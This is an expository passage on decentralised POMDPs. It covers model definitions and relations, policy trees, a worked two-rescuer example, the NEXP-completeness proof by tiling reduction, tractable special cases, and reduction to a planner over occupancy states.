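- $O(o\mid s',a)$, the probability that the agents receive the joint observation $o=(o_1,\dots,o_n)$ after joint action $a$ has led to state $s'$;
- $b_0$, a probability distribution over the initial state.

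At every step, each agent chooses an action based only on its own past actions and observations. The team earns $R(s,a)$, and the state changes to $s'$ with probability $T(s'\mid s,a)$. Each agent $i$ then receives only its own part $o_i$ of a joint observation. The aim is to find a joint policy that maximises the expected total reward over $h$ steps.

The observation function is joint because the agents' errors may be related. Fog, for example, can blur two robots' cameras at once. The rescuers' errors are independent, so both signals are correct with probability 0.64, exactly one with probability 0.32, and neither with probability 0.04.

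In the standard model the agents do not observe the reward. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis (2011) explain in *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* that a reward can carry information about the hidden state, and that the model should put all such information into the observations. For instance, a rescuer who saw the reward would know whether its partner had chosen the same door.

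A planner that knows the whole model computes the joint policy in advance and gives each agent its part. Each agent therefore knows the others' policies while acting, but not what they have observed. The model has no separate channel for messages, so if the agents can communicate, the modeller includes the messages among the actions and observations. Oliehoek and Amato (2016), in *A Concise Introduction to Decentralized POMDPs*, give the example of one agent marking a blackboard and another seeing the mark.

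### Variants and other names

Definitions of the model vary. Bernstein and colleagues start from one known state, and they let the observations and the reward depend on the old state, the joint action and the new state. They also add a threshold $K$ and ask whether any joint policy earns at least $K$, which gives the yes-or-no question that complexity theory requires. Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis use the form above, in which observations depend on the joint action and the new state. Karabulut and Braun (2026), in *The Curious Case of Exploding DecPOMDPs*, let observations depend on the new state alone, and note that this does not make the problem inherently easier.

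If each state also records the previous state and joint action, a function of the new state alone can reproduce Bernstein and colleagues' observation probabilities. This makes the set of states larger.

In the form above, the agents receive their first observation after their first action, but the rescuers receive their signals before they act. The formal version of their problem therefore needs an opening step in which their actions have no effect. Some authors also let agents see rewards. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), for example, an agent's history includes the rewards it has received.

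Papers define this model in similar ways but give it different names. According to Oliehoek and Amato, the "multiagent team decision problem" that Pynadath and Tambe introduced in 2002 is essentially the same model. *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019) calls it a "cooperative partially observable Markov game". Some deep-learning papers call it a stochastic game. For example, *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues, 2017) states that its cooperative task "can be described as a stochastic game G". The agents share one reward, but each receives its own observations and acts on its own history, so the task is a Dec-POMDP. A reader can tell which model a paper uses by checking whether each agent's policy takes as input the state, as in a stochastic game, or the agent's own history, as in a Dec-POMDP.

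### How the models are related

The models differ in the agents' rewards and in what the agents observe:

| What the agents observe | One agent | Several agents, shared reward | Several agents, separate rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each agent sees the state | MDP | MMDP (cooperative stochastic game) | Stochastic game |
| Private observations that together reveal the state | MDP | Dec-MDP | Jointly observable POSG |
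| Shared observations that may leave the state hidden | POMDP | MPOMDP | POSG with public observations |
| Private observations that may leave the state hidden even together | POMDP | Dec-POMDP | POSG |

A decentralised Markov decision process (Dec-MDP) is a Dec-POMDP in which the joint observation always determines the state. Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues, in *Transition-Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes*, study two Mars rovers that cannot communicate between sessions with ground control. Each rover knows only its own position and remaining resources, but together they know the whole state. Photographs of both sides of a rock are worth more as a pair, while a second spectrometer reading of the same rock adds little, so a rover's best choice depends on what the other is likely to do. The rescuers' problem is not a Dec-MDP, because both signals can be wrong. After two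 "left" signals, the probability that the victim is on the left is $0.64/(0.64+0.04)$, or about 0.94.

In a multiagent POMDP (MPOMDP), the agents share every observation immediately. Each agent also knows the joint policy, so it can work out the others' actions and compute the same belief as everyone else. The team can then follow a central plan, as in an MMDP. Oliehoek and Amato point out that an MPOMDP and a Dec-POMDP can have exactly the same tuple. The two models differ in the information agents have when they act, which is not part of the tuple.

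In a partially observable stochastic game (POSG), each agent has its own reward function $R_i$, so game theorists look for equilibria instead of a best joint policy. Garrido-Merchán notes that a POSG with equal rewards is the same object as a Dec-POMDP, and that two research communities ask different questions about it.

The models with a shared reward form a chain in which each contains the one before it:

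$$\text{MDP}\subset\text{MMDP}\subset\text{Dec-MDP}\subset\text{Dec-POMDP}\subset\text{POSG}.$$

An MDP is an MMDP with one agent. An MMDP is a Dec-MDP in which each agent's observation alone determines the state. A Dec-MDP is a Dec-POMDP by definition, and a Dec-POMDP is a POSG with equal rewards. An MPOMDP is a Dec-POMDP in which every agent receives the full joint observation. Stochastic games are also POSGs, but neither they nor Dec-POMDPs contain the other class, because stochastic games allow agents to have different rewards and Dec-POMDPs allow hidden states. The two classes overlap in the MMDPs.

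If the states, actions and rewards stay the same, more information never lowers the best achievable value, because agents can ignore information they do not need. A team that sees the state does at least as well as one that shares its observations, which does at least as well as one whose observations are private.

### Histories and policy trees

An agent's local history is the sequence of actions it has taken and observations it has received, $(a_{i,0},o_{i,1},\dots,a_{i,t-1},o_{i,t})$. After $t$ steps there are $(|A_i|\,|\Omega_i|)^t$ possible sequences. With three actions and two observations, there are 36 after two steps and 1,296 after four.

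An agent with a deterministic policy does not need to remember its actions, because it can reconstruct them from its observations and its policy. Its policy is therefore a map from observation sequences to actions, which can be drawn as a policy tree, as in a POMDP. The team has one tree per agent, and each agent follows its own tree without knowing which branch the others are on.

Oliehoek, Spaan and Vlassis prove that every finite-horizon Dec-POMDP has an optimal joint policy that is deterministic, so randomising gives the team no advantage. If the policies of all agents but one are fixed, a randomised policy for the remaining agent earns a weighted average of what its deterministic policies earn, so at least one deterministic policy does at least as well. Replacing the agents' policies in this way, one agent at a time, never lowers the team's value. The argument fails when agents have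 separate rewards, because a replacement that suits one agent may harm another. In matching pennies, for example, both players randomise in the only equilibrium.

A planner could therefore list every deterministic joint policy, evaluate each one and keep the best. A tree for horizon $h$ has $(|\Omega_i|^h-1)/(|\Omega_i|-1)$ nodes, and each node can hold any of the $|A_i|$ actions, so agent $i$ has

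$$|A_i|^{(|\Omega_i|^h-1)/(|\Omega_i|-1)}$$

trees to choose from. With three actions and two observations per agent, two agents have the following numbers of policies:

| Horizon | Nodes in one tree | Trees per agent | Joint policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 27 | 729 |
| 3 | 7 | 2,187 | 4,782,969 |
| 4 | 15 | 14,348,907 | about $2\times10^{14}$ |

The number of trees grows exponentially with the number of nodes, which itself grows exponentially with the horizon. For a larger test problem in which two robots push boxes, with four actions and five observations each, Oliehoek and Amato give about $7\times10^{187}$ joint policies at horizon 4.

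The number of policies is only part of the difficulty. If the two agents in the table shared their observations, they could choose among nine joint actions at the first step and after each of four joint observations, which gives $9^5=59{,}049$ central policies at horizon 2 instead of 729. This larger problem is easier to solve, because the planner can choose the best joint action separately after each joint observation. With private observations, agent 1's action after its first observation must suit both of the observations that agent 2 may have received, so the planner has to choose the entries of the two trees together.

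Symmetry can shorten the list of joint policies. Karabulut and Braun consider interchangeable agents, for which transitions, rewards and observation probabilities depend only on how many agents take each action or receive each observation. In their example, 12 agents with two actions and two observations each have 8 possible trees at horizon 2, which makes $8^{12}$, or about 69 billion, joint policies. But the value depends only on how many agents follow each tree, and there are 50,388 possible combinations of these counts. For a fixed horizon, this number grows polynomially with the number of agents. It still grows very quickly with the horizon, because the number of trees per agent does.

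### The value of a joint policy

To evaluate a joint policy $\pi$, a planner follows the state and everyone's observations together. Let $\bar o=(\bar o_1,\dots,\bar o_n)$ be the joint observation history, so that the policy prescribes the joint action $a=(\pi_1(\bar o_1),\dots,\pi_n(\bar o_n))$. Then

$$V^\pi(s,\bar o)=R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\sum_{o}O(o\mid s',a)\,V^\pi(s',\bar o\,o),$$

where $\bar o\,o$ is the history extended by the new joint observation. At the last step only the reward $R(s,a)$ remains. The value of the joint policy is the average over the initial states, $V(\pi)=\sum_s b_0(s)\,V^\pi(s,\varnothing)$, where $\varnothing$ is the empty history.

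The equation resembles the Bellman equation but has no maximum, so it can evaluate a given joint policy but cannot find the best one. Adding a maximum over $a$ would make the chosen joint action depend on the hidden state and on every agent's observations, so no agent could carry out its part.

For the rescuers, suppose each enters the door that its signal indicates. The opening step pays nothing and delivers the signals. Whichever door hides the victim, both rescuers then choose correctly with probability 0.64, they split up with probability 0.32, and both choose wrongly with probability 0.04. The value is

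$$0.64\times10+0.32\,p+0.04\times(-10)=6+0.32\,p.$$

### The two rescuers, solved

If both rescuers saw the victim, they would always enter the correct door and earn 10.

If the rescuers could pool their signals, they would enter the indicated door together whenever the signals agreed, which happens with probability 0.68. This earns $10\times(0.941-0.059)$, or about 8.82, on average. When the signals disagree, the two doors are equally likely and any shared choice earns 0 on average. The expected reward with pooled signals is therefore $0.68\times8.82=6.0$.

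With private signals, each rescuer has four possible rules: always enter left, always enter right, follow the signal, or do the opposite of the signal. That gives 16 joint policies, which fall into seven groups:

| Joint policy | Value | $p=-2$ | $p=-20$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both always enter the same door | $0$ | 0 | 0 |
| Both follow their signals | $6+0.32p$ | 5.36 | −0.4 |
| One follows its signal, the other always enters one door | $3+0.5p$ | 2 | −7 |
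| One follows its signal, the other does the opposite | $0.68p$ | −1.36 | −13.6 |
| They always enter different doors | $p$ | −2 | −20 |
| One does the opposite, the other always enters one door | $-3+0.5p$ | −4 | −13 |
| Both do the opposite of their signals | $-6+0.32p$ | −6.64 | −12.4 |

For any negative $p$, the best value is the larger of 0 and $6+0.32p$. The two are equal at $p=-18.75$. If the penalty for splitting up is more severe than this, the rescuers should ignore their signals and always enter the same door, agreed in advance. Garrido-Merchán concludes that when agents trained on such tasks ignore their observations, they may have failed to learn or may have found the optimal policy, and that the penalty for poor coordination helps distinguish the two cases.

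Garrido-Merchán also concludes that the penalty for miscoordination, not the quality of the information, determines whether private signals are worth using. But the example varies only the penalty, and the accuracy of the signals matters too. If each signal is correct with probability $q$, following the signals earns $10(2q-1)+2q(1-q)\,p$. The rescuers should therefore ignore their signals when $p$ is below about −44 if $q = 0.9$, and when $p$ is below about −4.2 if $q = 0.6$.

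The table also contains poor equilibria. When $p=-20$, both rescuers following their signals is a Nash equilibrium. It is worth −0.4, below the optimum of 0, but if one rescuer alone switches to a fixed door, the value falls to −7. When $p=-10$, following the signals is optimal and worth 2.8. Always entering the same door is worth 0, but it is also an equilibrium, because the value falls to −2 if one rescuer alone starts to follow its signal. A planner that improves one agent at a time can therefore get stuck with a team that uses private information it should ignore, or ignores information it should use.

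If rescuer 1 sends its signal to rescuer 2 and both follow it, they never split up, and their expected reward is $0.8\times10-0.2\times10=6.0$. Pooling both signals would give the same expected reward, because the second signal either agrees with the first or makes the two doors equally likely, so it never improves the decision. The message raises the expected reward by 0.64 when $p=-2$ and by 6.0 when $p=-20$.

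### Why a belief over the state is not enough

The lone agent in a POMDP can replace its history with a belief, and a rescuer can compute a belief too. After a "left" signal, it believes that the victim is on the left with probability 0.8. This belief does not determine what it should do. With $p=-20$, the expected rewards are:

| Partner's policy | Enter left | Enter right |
|---|---|---|
| Always enters left | 6 | −20 |
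| Always enters right | −20 | −6 |
| Follows its own signal | −0.4 | −13.6 |

The rescuer's belief about the victim is the same in every row, but its best action changes. If the partner always enters right, the rescuer should also go right, even though the victim is probably on the left.

Knowing the partner's policy is still not sufficient if that policy depends on private observations. The rescuer then needs the probability of each combination of door and partner's signal. After its own "left" signal, these are:

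| | Partner's signal is "left" | Partner's signal is "right" |
|---|---|---|
| **Victim on the left** | 0.64 | 0.16 |
| **Victim on the right** | 0.04 | 0.16 |

If the partner follows its signal and the rescuer enters left, the table gives $0.64\times10+0.04\times(-10)+0.32p$, which is $6+0.32p$ again.

Updating a belief requires the latest joint action, but an agent in a Dec-POMDP knows only its own action. To infer its partners' actions, it must consider everything they may have observed. With two possible observations per step, a partner has 1,024 possible observation histories after ten steps, and the agent needs a probability for each combination of history and state. The number of histories doubles with every step, whereas a POMDP belief always has one probability per state.

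Oliehoek and Amato describe a "multiagent belief", which is a probability distribution over the state and the policy trees that the other agents will follow from now on. An agent can use this distribution to compute its best response, and can update it after each action and observation. But the agent needs to know the others' policies to construct it, and a planner that is still searching for the best joint policy does not have them yet. The planner can use multiagent beliefs only to test assumptions, for example by computing agent 1's best response if agent 2 followed a particular tree.

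An agent that knows nothing about its partners' policies faces a regress, because it must consider what a partner believes, including what the partner believes about the agent, and so on. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi formalised this in 2005 as the interactive POMDP, and made it finite by stopping after a fixed number of levels. A Dec-POMDP planner avoids the regress because it chooses all the policies itself. It can work with one probability distribution over the state and all the agents' histories, called the occupancy state, but no agent can compute the corresponding distribution for the current run without seeing the others' observations.

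Some problems have enough structure that agents do not need their observation histories. In Becker and colleagues' Mars rover problem, each of two rovers moves and uses resources independently of the other and observes its own local state exactly. Its past observations therefore give it no further information about either rover's future, so its policy can depend on its current local state alone. The planner must still choose the two policies together, because the value of one rover's data depends on what the other collects.

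### Origins in team decision theory

Economists studied one-step versions of the problem long before the Dec-POMDP was named. Oliehoek and Amato trace the model to the team theory of Jacob Marschak, who published on it in 1955, and Roy Radner. In *The Application of Linear Programming to Team Decision Problems* (1959), Radner describes a team problem as one in which several decisions can depend on different information and lead to a common random payoff. Team theory also covers what information each decision should depend on, which includes questions such as the value of a message between the rescuers.

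Gupta, Yüksel and colleagues (2015), in *On the Existence of Optimal Policies*, call a team static if each member's information depends only on chance, and dynamic if one member's action can affect what another knows. The rescuers form a static team. In 1962 Radner proved that for a class of static teams with smooth, strictly convex costs, a joint policy that no single member can improve is the unique best policy overall. Teams in this class therefore cannot get stuck in a poor equilibrium, though the rescuers can. If the uncertainty is Gaussian and the costs are quadratic, each member's best rule is also a linear function of its information.

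Hans Witsenhausen, a control theorist, showed in 1968 that the optimal rules in a dynamic team can be nonlinear even when uncertainty is Gaussian and costs are quadratic, as in Radner's case. In Witsenhausen's counterexample, the first agent sees a random number exactly and can change it at a cost. The second agent sees the changed number with noise and tries to guess it. The first agent's action therefore affects what the second agent can infer from its observation. For some costs, moving the number to one of a few widely spaced values, which the second agent can tell apart despite the noise, works better than any linear rule.

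An action in a Dec-POMDP can have the same double effect, changing both the state and what the other agents learn about it. In 2015, Gupta and colleagues reported that no one had yet found the optimal rules for the counterexample in explicit form, although an optimum provably exists. Researchers still study the counterexample, for example in *General Decentralized Stochastic Optimal Control via Change of Measure* (2025).

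## What complexity proofs show about planning with private information

Two agents, each with three actions and two observations, have about $2\times10^{14}$ joint policies at horizon 4. This number alone does not prove that planning is hard, because a POMDP also has enormous numbers of policy trees and planners discard most of them. Computational complexity theory can address whether any possible algorithm could do the same for a Dec-POMDP.

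### The classes

Complexity theorists work with yes-or-no questions, here "does any joint policy earn at least $K$?". They measure the time or memory that an algorithm needs against the size of the input, which is the length of the written model. Finding the best value is at least as hard as answering the question, because anyone who knows the best value can compare it with $K$. Five classes of questions matter here:

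- P contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time, for example in time proportional to the square of the input size.
- NP contains the questions whose "yes" answers have a certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
- PSPACE contains the questions that an algorithm can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it runs.
- EXP contains the questions that an algorithm can answer in exponential time.
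- NEXP contains the questions whose "yes" answers have a certificate, possibly an exponentially long one, that an algorithm can check in exponential time.

Each class contains the ones before it. Mathematicians have proved that P differs from EXP, but they have not proved that any two neighbours in the list differ.

A reduction efficiently converts every instance of one question into an instance of another with the same answer. A question is hard for a class if every question in the class reduces to it, and complete for the class if it also belongs to the class. Complete questions are therefore among the hardest in the class.

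### From one agent to two

Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis classified the single-agent models in 1987, and Bernstein and colleagues added the decentralised ones. With a finite horizon shorter than the number of states, the results are:

| Model | Complexity |
|---|---|
| MDP | P-complete |
| MMDP | polynomial in the number of states and joint actions |
| POMDP | PSPACE-complete |
| Dec-MDP, two or more agents | NEXP-complete |
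| Dec-POMDP, two or more agents | NEXP-complete |

An MMDP is easy to solve only relative to the size of its input, because an explicit model has a separate entry for every joint action. An MPOMDP is a POMDP with joint actions and joint observations, so it has the same complexity class.

A POMDP planner needs little memory because it can explore the possible futures one branch at a time. It finds the best action after one history, keeps its value and erases the rest of the branch. With private observations, the same history of agent 1 can occur on several branches, and the planner must choose the same action on each, so it has to store its earlier choices. The number of these choices grows exponentially with the horizon.

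### Guessing and checking a joint policy

Bernstein and colleagues show that the Dec-POMDP decision problem is in NEXP by using the joint policy as the certificate. An algorithm guesses a policy tree for each agent, evaluates this joint policy over every possible sequence of joint observations, and compares its value with $K$. There are exponentially many sequences, so the check takes exponential time.

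This argument requires the horizon to be shorter than the number of states. A horizon of 1,000,000 takes only seven digits to write, so without the condition a short input could describe an exponentially long task. The agents' histories would then be exponentially long, and the policy trees would be too large to write down in exponential time. With the condition, every history is shorter than the number of states and the trees have at most exponential size. The hardness result holds without the condition, because a problem that allows any horizon includes the problems with short ones. Bernstein and colleagues call the condition unusual and leave open how much harder long horizons can make the problem.

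### Hardness: a tiling puzzle for two agents

A tiling puzzle consists of an $n\times n$ board, a set of tile types, and two lists of which types may be placed side by side and which may be placed one above the other. The question is whether a valid tiling exists with type 0 in the corner square (0,0). This question is NEXP-complete because the input gives $n$ in binary, so the board has exponentially more squares than $n$ has digits. For example, $n=1024$ takes only eleven binary digits to write, but the board has 1,048,576 squares.

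Bernstein and colleagues convert any such puzzle into a two-agent Dec-MDP whose best value is 0 if a valid tiling exists and negative if none does. Each agent is asked about one random square, as if both held a copy of the same finished board. Every reward is 0 or −1, so the expected total is 0 only if the team makes no mistake in any run that can occur.

The Dec-MDP has to stay small, and this makes the construction difficult. For $n=1024$ there are about $10^{12}$ pairs of squares, so the state cannot store the two addresses. The process instead goes through five phases, with these lengths when $n=1024$:

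1. **Select (1 step).** The process randomly picks one bit position in each agent's future address and a value for that bit. It will remember no other address bits. Agent 1 sees the stored bit of agent 2's address and its position, and agent 2 sees the same for agent 1. Neither agent sees which of its own bits the process has stored.
2. **Generate (21 steps).** The process sends each agent a random address bit by bit, consistent with the stored bit, and forgets the other bits as it goes.
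3. **Query (1 step).** Each agent names a tile type for its square. The state stores both types, and each agent can see only its own.
4. **Echo (20 steps).** Each agent repeats its address bit by bit. The team loses 1 if an agent gives the wrong value at its stored position. Meanwhile, a small automaton compares the two streams of bits. It determines whether the squares are the same, horizontal neighbours, vertical neighbours or none of these, and a separate flag records whether both are the corner.
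5. **Test (1 step).** The team loses 1 if the agents named different types for the same square, types that may not be neighbours for neighbouring squares, or a type other than 0 when both were asked about the corner.

Each part of the state is visible to at least one agent, so the problem is a Dec-MDP. This requirement also explains why the process must collect both agents' tiles before comparing them, since both agents can see the result.

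Bernstein and colleagues give an example run on a $4\times4$ board. Agent 1 receives the bits 1, 0, 1, 0 and agent 2 receives 0, 1, 1, 0. The first two bits give the column and the last two give the row, with the lowest bit first, so the squares are (1,1) and (2,1). Agent 1 names type 0 and agent 2 names type 1. The puzzle allows these types side by side and both agents echo their addresses correctly, so the team earns 0.

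If a valid tiling exists, the agents agree on one in advance and always answer from it. How hard it is to find or store the tiling does not matter, because the question is only whether a joint policy with value 0 exists.

If no valid tiling exists, the agents must cheat to earn 0, and Bernstein and colleagues show that every way of cheating risks a loss. An agent might misreport its address so that the process compares the wrong squares. But it does not know which bit the process has stored, so any false bit may be the one that the process checks. Its partner knows which bit that is but has no safe way to pass this on. During the echo, an agent can observe its partner's behaviour only through the running comparison, which the partner could influence only by misreporting a bit itself. The first false bit in any run therefore risks a loss.

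An agent might instead name different types for the same square, depending on what it has seen of its partner's address. If the bit it can see matches the same bit of its own address, the partner may have received the same square, and Bernstein and colleagues call the query "dangerous". The agent must then name the type that its partner would name in any dangerous query about that square, because the two queries can occur in the same run. All dangerous queries about a square therefore receive the same answer, and together these answers fill one board. In the example run, agent 2's query is dangerous because the third bit is 1 in both addresses. Agent 1's query is not, because it can see that its partner's second bit is 1 while its own is 0.

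The agents might also share a board that contains an error. Two neighbouring squares lie in the same row or the same column, so their addresses have at least one bit in common. The process sometimes stores this common bit for both agents. Both queries are then dangerous, both agents answer from the shared board, and the test detects the error. A team that never loses must therefore have a valid tiling.

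A single agent could pass this test without a consistent board, because it would know both addresses when it chose the tiles and could pick a second tile that fits the first. The proof depends on querying two agents separately, which is why the jump in complexity occurs as soon as there are two.

### What the theorem rules out

No polynomial-time algorithm can solve every finite-horizon Dec-MDP or Dec-POMDP, even with two agents. This result does not depend on any unproved assumption. Every problem in NEXP can be reduced in polynomial time to planning for a Dec-MDP, and some of those problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, because NEXP contains EXP and P differs from EXP. Planning for finite-horizon POMDPs is PSPACE-complete. Most complexity theorists expect that PSPACE-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, but nobody has proved it.

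Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1982 that a simple decision problem for two separate decision makers is NP-complete, and concluded in 1986 that decentralised control of MDPs is at least NP-hard. These results did not rule out a fast algorithm, since P might equal NP.

If EXP differs from NEXP, which is unproved, the worst instances take more than exponential time. This would still allow methods much faster than listing and evaluating every joint policy, which takes doubly exponential time. The theorem also limits conversions to simpler models. As Garrido-Merchán points out, a polynomial-time conversion of every Dec-POMDP into a POMDP of polynomial size would imply that PSPACE, EXP and NEXP are all the same class. An exact conversion can still exist if the resulting model can be exponentially large.

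### Infinite horizons and approximate answers

With an infinite horizon the threshold question is undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly for every instance. Bernstein and colleagues derive this from a 1999 proof by Madani, Hanks and Condon that the infinite-horizon POMDP problem is undecidable under several ways of totalling the reward. A POMDP is a special case of a Dec-POMDP, so the result extends to Dec-POMDPs. It also extends to Dec-MDPs, because one can add to any POMDP a second agent that sees the state but affects nothing. The two agents' observations together then reveal the state, but the agent that acts still knows no more than it did in the POMDP.

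When future rewards are discounted, good approximations are still possible even though the exact question is undecidable. If every reward lies between 0 and 1 and $\gamma=0.9$, all the rewards after step 66 add up to less than 0.01, so a planner can ignore them and solve a finite problem. Even with only two possible observations per step, however, each agent's policy tree would have about $7\times10^{19}$ nodes. Without discounting, later rewards keep their full weight. Garrido-Merchán notes that for undiscounted criteria, such as the average reward per step, even the approximate POMDP problem is undecidable.

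The tiling proof does not show that finding a nearly optimal joint policy for a finite horizon is NEXP-hard. Suppose both agents echo their addresses correctly and always name type 0. They can lose only if their two random squares are the same or neighbours in the tested order, which happens with probability about $3/n^2$. For $n=1024$, their expected reward is therefore at least about −0.000003, whether or not a valid tiling exists. In this construction, it is hard to tell whether the best expected reward is 0 or slightly negative, but a nearly optimal policy is trivial to find.

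*The Complexity of Multiagent Systems* (2003), by Rabinovich, Goldman and Rosenschein, closes this gap. It models the agents as provers in a multi-prover interactive protocol, where a verifier with limited computing power questions several provers that cannot talk to each other. In 1991 Babai, Fortnow and Lund showed that such protocols can decide every problem in NEXP, and that provers who defend a false claim fail with high probability. The best achievable value is therefore much higher for true claims than for false ones, so even a rough estimate of it shows whether a claim is true.

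Goldman and Zilberstein (2004) report in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* that approximating the optimal solution of a Dec-MDP is still NEXP-complete. *Risk-seeking conservative policy iteration with agent-state based policies for Dec-POMDPs* (2026) cites the same result for Dec-POMDPs. The result applies to planners that guarantee a small error on every instance, but not to methods that stop at a policy no single agent can improve, or to methods that usually do well but offer no guarantee.

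### Conditions that make planning easier

The tiling proof uses a process in which each agent's observations depend on what the other does. Several research groups have asked how much easier the problem becomes when the agents affect one another less. Becker, Zilberstein and colleagues (2004), in *Solving Transition Independent Decentralized Markov Decision Processes*, divide the state into a local part $s_i$ for each agent, and allow external features, such as the time of day, that agents may observe but cannot influence. Leaving those features aside, they define four conditions:

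- **Transition independence:** each agent's next local state depends only on its own local state and action, so that $T(s'\mid s,a)=\prod_i T_i(s_i'\mid s_i,a_i)$.
- **Observation independence:** each agent's observation depends only on its own local states and action.
- **Local full observability:** each agent's observation reveals its own local state.
- **Reward independence:** each agent has a local reward, and maximising every local reward also maximises the team's reward, as when the team's reward is their sum.

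Goldman and Zilberstein illustrate transition and observation independence with two robots that must meet on a grid. If the robots can push the same obstacle from opposite sides, their transitions are no longer independent. If one robot's torch changes what the other can see, their observations are no longer independent.

If a Dec-MDP satisfies all four conditions, it splits into a separate MDP for each agent and planning is P-complete. A Dec-MDP with independent transitions and observations can still have a reward that links the agents, as with the two Mars rovers. Goldman and Zilberstein prove that this class is NP-complete. They first show that each agent's observation must reveal its own local state, because the joint observation reveals the whole state and the partner's observation provides no information about this agent's part.

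Like the rovers, each agent can therefore ignore its observation history, so its policy fits in a table with one entry per local state and time step. With 100 local states and 20 steps, the table has 2,000 entries, whereas a policy tree over 100 observations would have about $10^{38}$ nodes. An algorithm can check a guessed set of tables in polynomial time, so the problem is in NP. It is also NP-hard because it includes, as a special case, the two-person decision problem that Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis studied in 1982. Goldman and Zilberstein left open whether the problem is also easier than NEXP when the joint observation does not reveal the state.

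In a goal-oriented Dec-MDP, every action has a cost, and the team earns an extra reward if it is in a goal state when time runs out. Adding a goal does not by itself make planning easier, because the tiling construction can include a goal state that the agents reach only if they pass the test. However, planning is P-complete if there is a single goal state, transitions and observations are independent, all actions cost the same, and the agents exchange no information. Each agent then follows its quickest route to its own part of the goal.

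With several possible meeting places, a robot that has been blown off course might switch to a different one while its partner keeps going to the original. Planning remains P-complete if switching is never better for the team than continuing to the meeting place whose pair of routes has the highest value. This must hold from every local state that a robot can reach on its route there, assuming its partner carries on. A planner can then compute each robot's best route to each meeting place separately, evaluate each pair of routes and keep the best pair.

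Allen and Zilberstein, in *Complexity of Decentralized Control*, test how far these conditions can be relaxed:

| Dec-MDP with a finite horizon | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Goal-oriented, no other condition | NEXP-complete |
| Independent rewards only | NEXP-complete |
| Independent rewards and visible local states, but one agent's earlier actions can change the other's transitions | NEXP-complete |
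| Independent transitions and observations, joint reward | NP-complete |
| The same, with one goal or no reason to switch goals, and equal action costs | P-complete |
| Independent transitions, observations and rewards | P-complete |

The third row covers tasks in which one agent must finish a preparatory job before the other can succeed. This dependency lets the proof move the penalty for a bad tiling into one agent's later rewards, so each agent's reward can stay local while the problem remains as hard as before. The complexity falls to the level of NP if the number of dependencies grows only logarithmically with the number of states. Allen and Zilberstein also show that a model in which agents can affect each other only by changing which actions are available is NEXP-complete. Links between the agents' rewards therefore add much less complexity than links between their transitions, even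 if there are only moderately many transition links.

### Interchangeable agents

The NEXP theorem already applies to two agents, and its hard instances grow through the state set and the horizon. Large teams add a separate difficulty, since the number of joint policies is exponential in the number of agents. Karabulut and Braun remove this exponential dependence by counting how many agents follow each policy tree, as in the example of the 12 interchangeable agents. Their method also works when the team consists of a few groups whose members have the same actions and observations and can swap them without changing the transitions, rewards or observation probabilities.

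An earlier method by Braun and colleagues counted how many agents took each action and received each observation. This shrank the model but enlarged the set of policies, because each group's policy had to specify a response to every possible count of observations. Karabulut and Braun avoid this by leaving each agent's policy tree unchanged, and they prove that the best value is the same as in the original problem. Their planning algorithm builds the trees from the last step backwards and removes those that are never better than the alternatives. Its running time is polynomial in the number of agents if the number of groups, the action and observation sets and the horizon are fixed.

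For a fixed horizon, the number of ways to distribute $n$ agents over the trees grows as a polynomial in $n$, but its degree, which is one less than the number of trees, rises steeply with the horizon. With one group, two actions and two observations, the degree is 7 at horizon 2, 127 at horizon 3 and 32,767 at horizon 4. Counting also saves little in small teams. For two agents with three actions and two observations at horizon 2, it reduces 729 joint policies only to 378. Karabulut and Braun conclude that the method is worthwhile only when there are many agents.

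### Worst cases and typical problems

NEXP-completeness describes how the computation needed for the hardest instances grows with input size. It does not give the running time for any one problem or show how many practical problems resemble the hardest ones. The hard instances in the proof encode tiling puzzles, with random addresses and a penalty for any inconsistent answer. The proof gives no reason to expect that two rovers collecting rock samples face a problem with this structure.

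There is some evidence that problems in these classes are often easier than the worst case. The algorithm of Becker and colleagues solved, in a reasonable time, many problems that were large for Dec-MDP solvers in 2004, even though the problem class is NP-complete. Allen and Zilberstein mention empirical results suggesting that tasks with event-based links between agents are easier on average, although these tasks are NEXP-complete. However, Seuken and Zilberstein (2005), in *Formal Models and Algorithms for Decentralized Control of Multiple Agents*, judged that optimal algorithms for the general problem had mostly theoretical significance. Their judgement applied to the solvers of 2005, and only measurements on actual problems can test it.

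The proofs also assume that the planner knows the complete model. Garrido-Merchán warns against confusing the difficulty of planning with the amount of experience a learning agent needs. A learner with unlimited data could reconstruct the model, but it would still face the same computation to guarantee an optimal policy. These theorems do not cover learners that look for a good policy without a guarantee.

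## Information sharing and exact reductions to a single planner

A Dec-POMDP can be converted exactly into an exponentially larger single-agent problem, to which methods developed for MDPs and POMDPs apply. The decision maker in this problem chooses a rule for each agent rather than an action. The rule specifies what the agent should do after anything it might have observed.

### A planner that chooses rules

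At step $t$, agent $i$ has a local history $\theta_i$. A decision rule $d_i$ assigns an action to each possible $\theta_i$, and a joint decision rule $d=(d_1,\dots,d_n)$ contains one rule per agent. A central planner can build a joint policy by choosing a joint decision rule for each step in order, up to the horizon. It does this before the agents start, so it receives no observations and knows only the model, the initial distribution $b_0$ and the rules it has already chosen.

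Dibangoye, Amato and colleagues (2016), in *Optimally Solving Dec-POMDPs as Continuous-State MDPs*, replace this growing list of rules with the occupancy state. It gives the probability $\xi_t(s,\theta)$ that the hidden state is $s$ and the agents' joint history is $\theta=(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n)$, if they follow the rules chosen so far. Once the planner picks the next joint rule $d$, the new occupancy state is

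$$\xi_{t+1}\big(s',(\theta,a,o)\big)=\sum_s \xi_t(s,\theta)\,T(s'\mid s,a)\,O(o\mid s',a),\qquad a=d(\theta),$$

and histories that contain any other joint action have probability zero. The formula resembles the belief update in a POMDP without the denominator. A POMDP agent divides by the probability of what it has just observed, whereas this planner observes nothing and keeps every possibility. The update is therefore deterministic, even though the agents' world is random.

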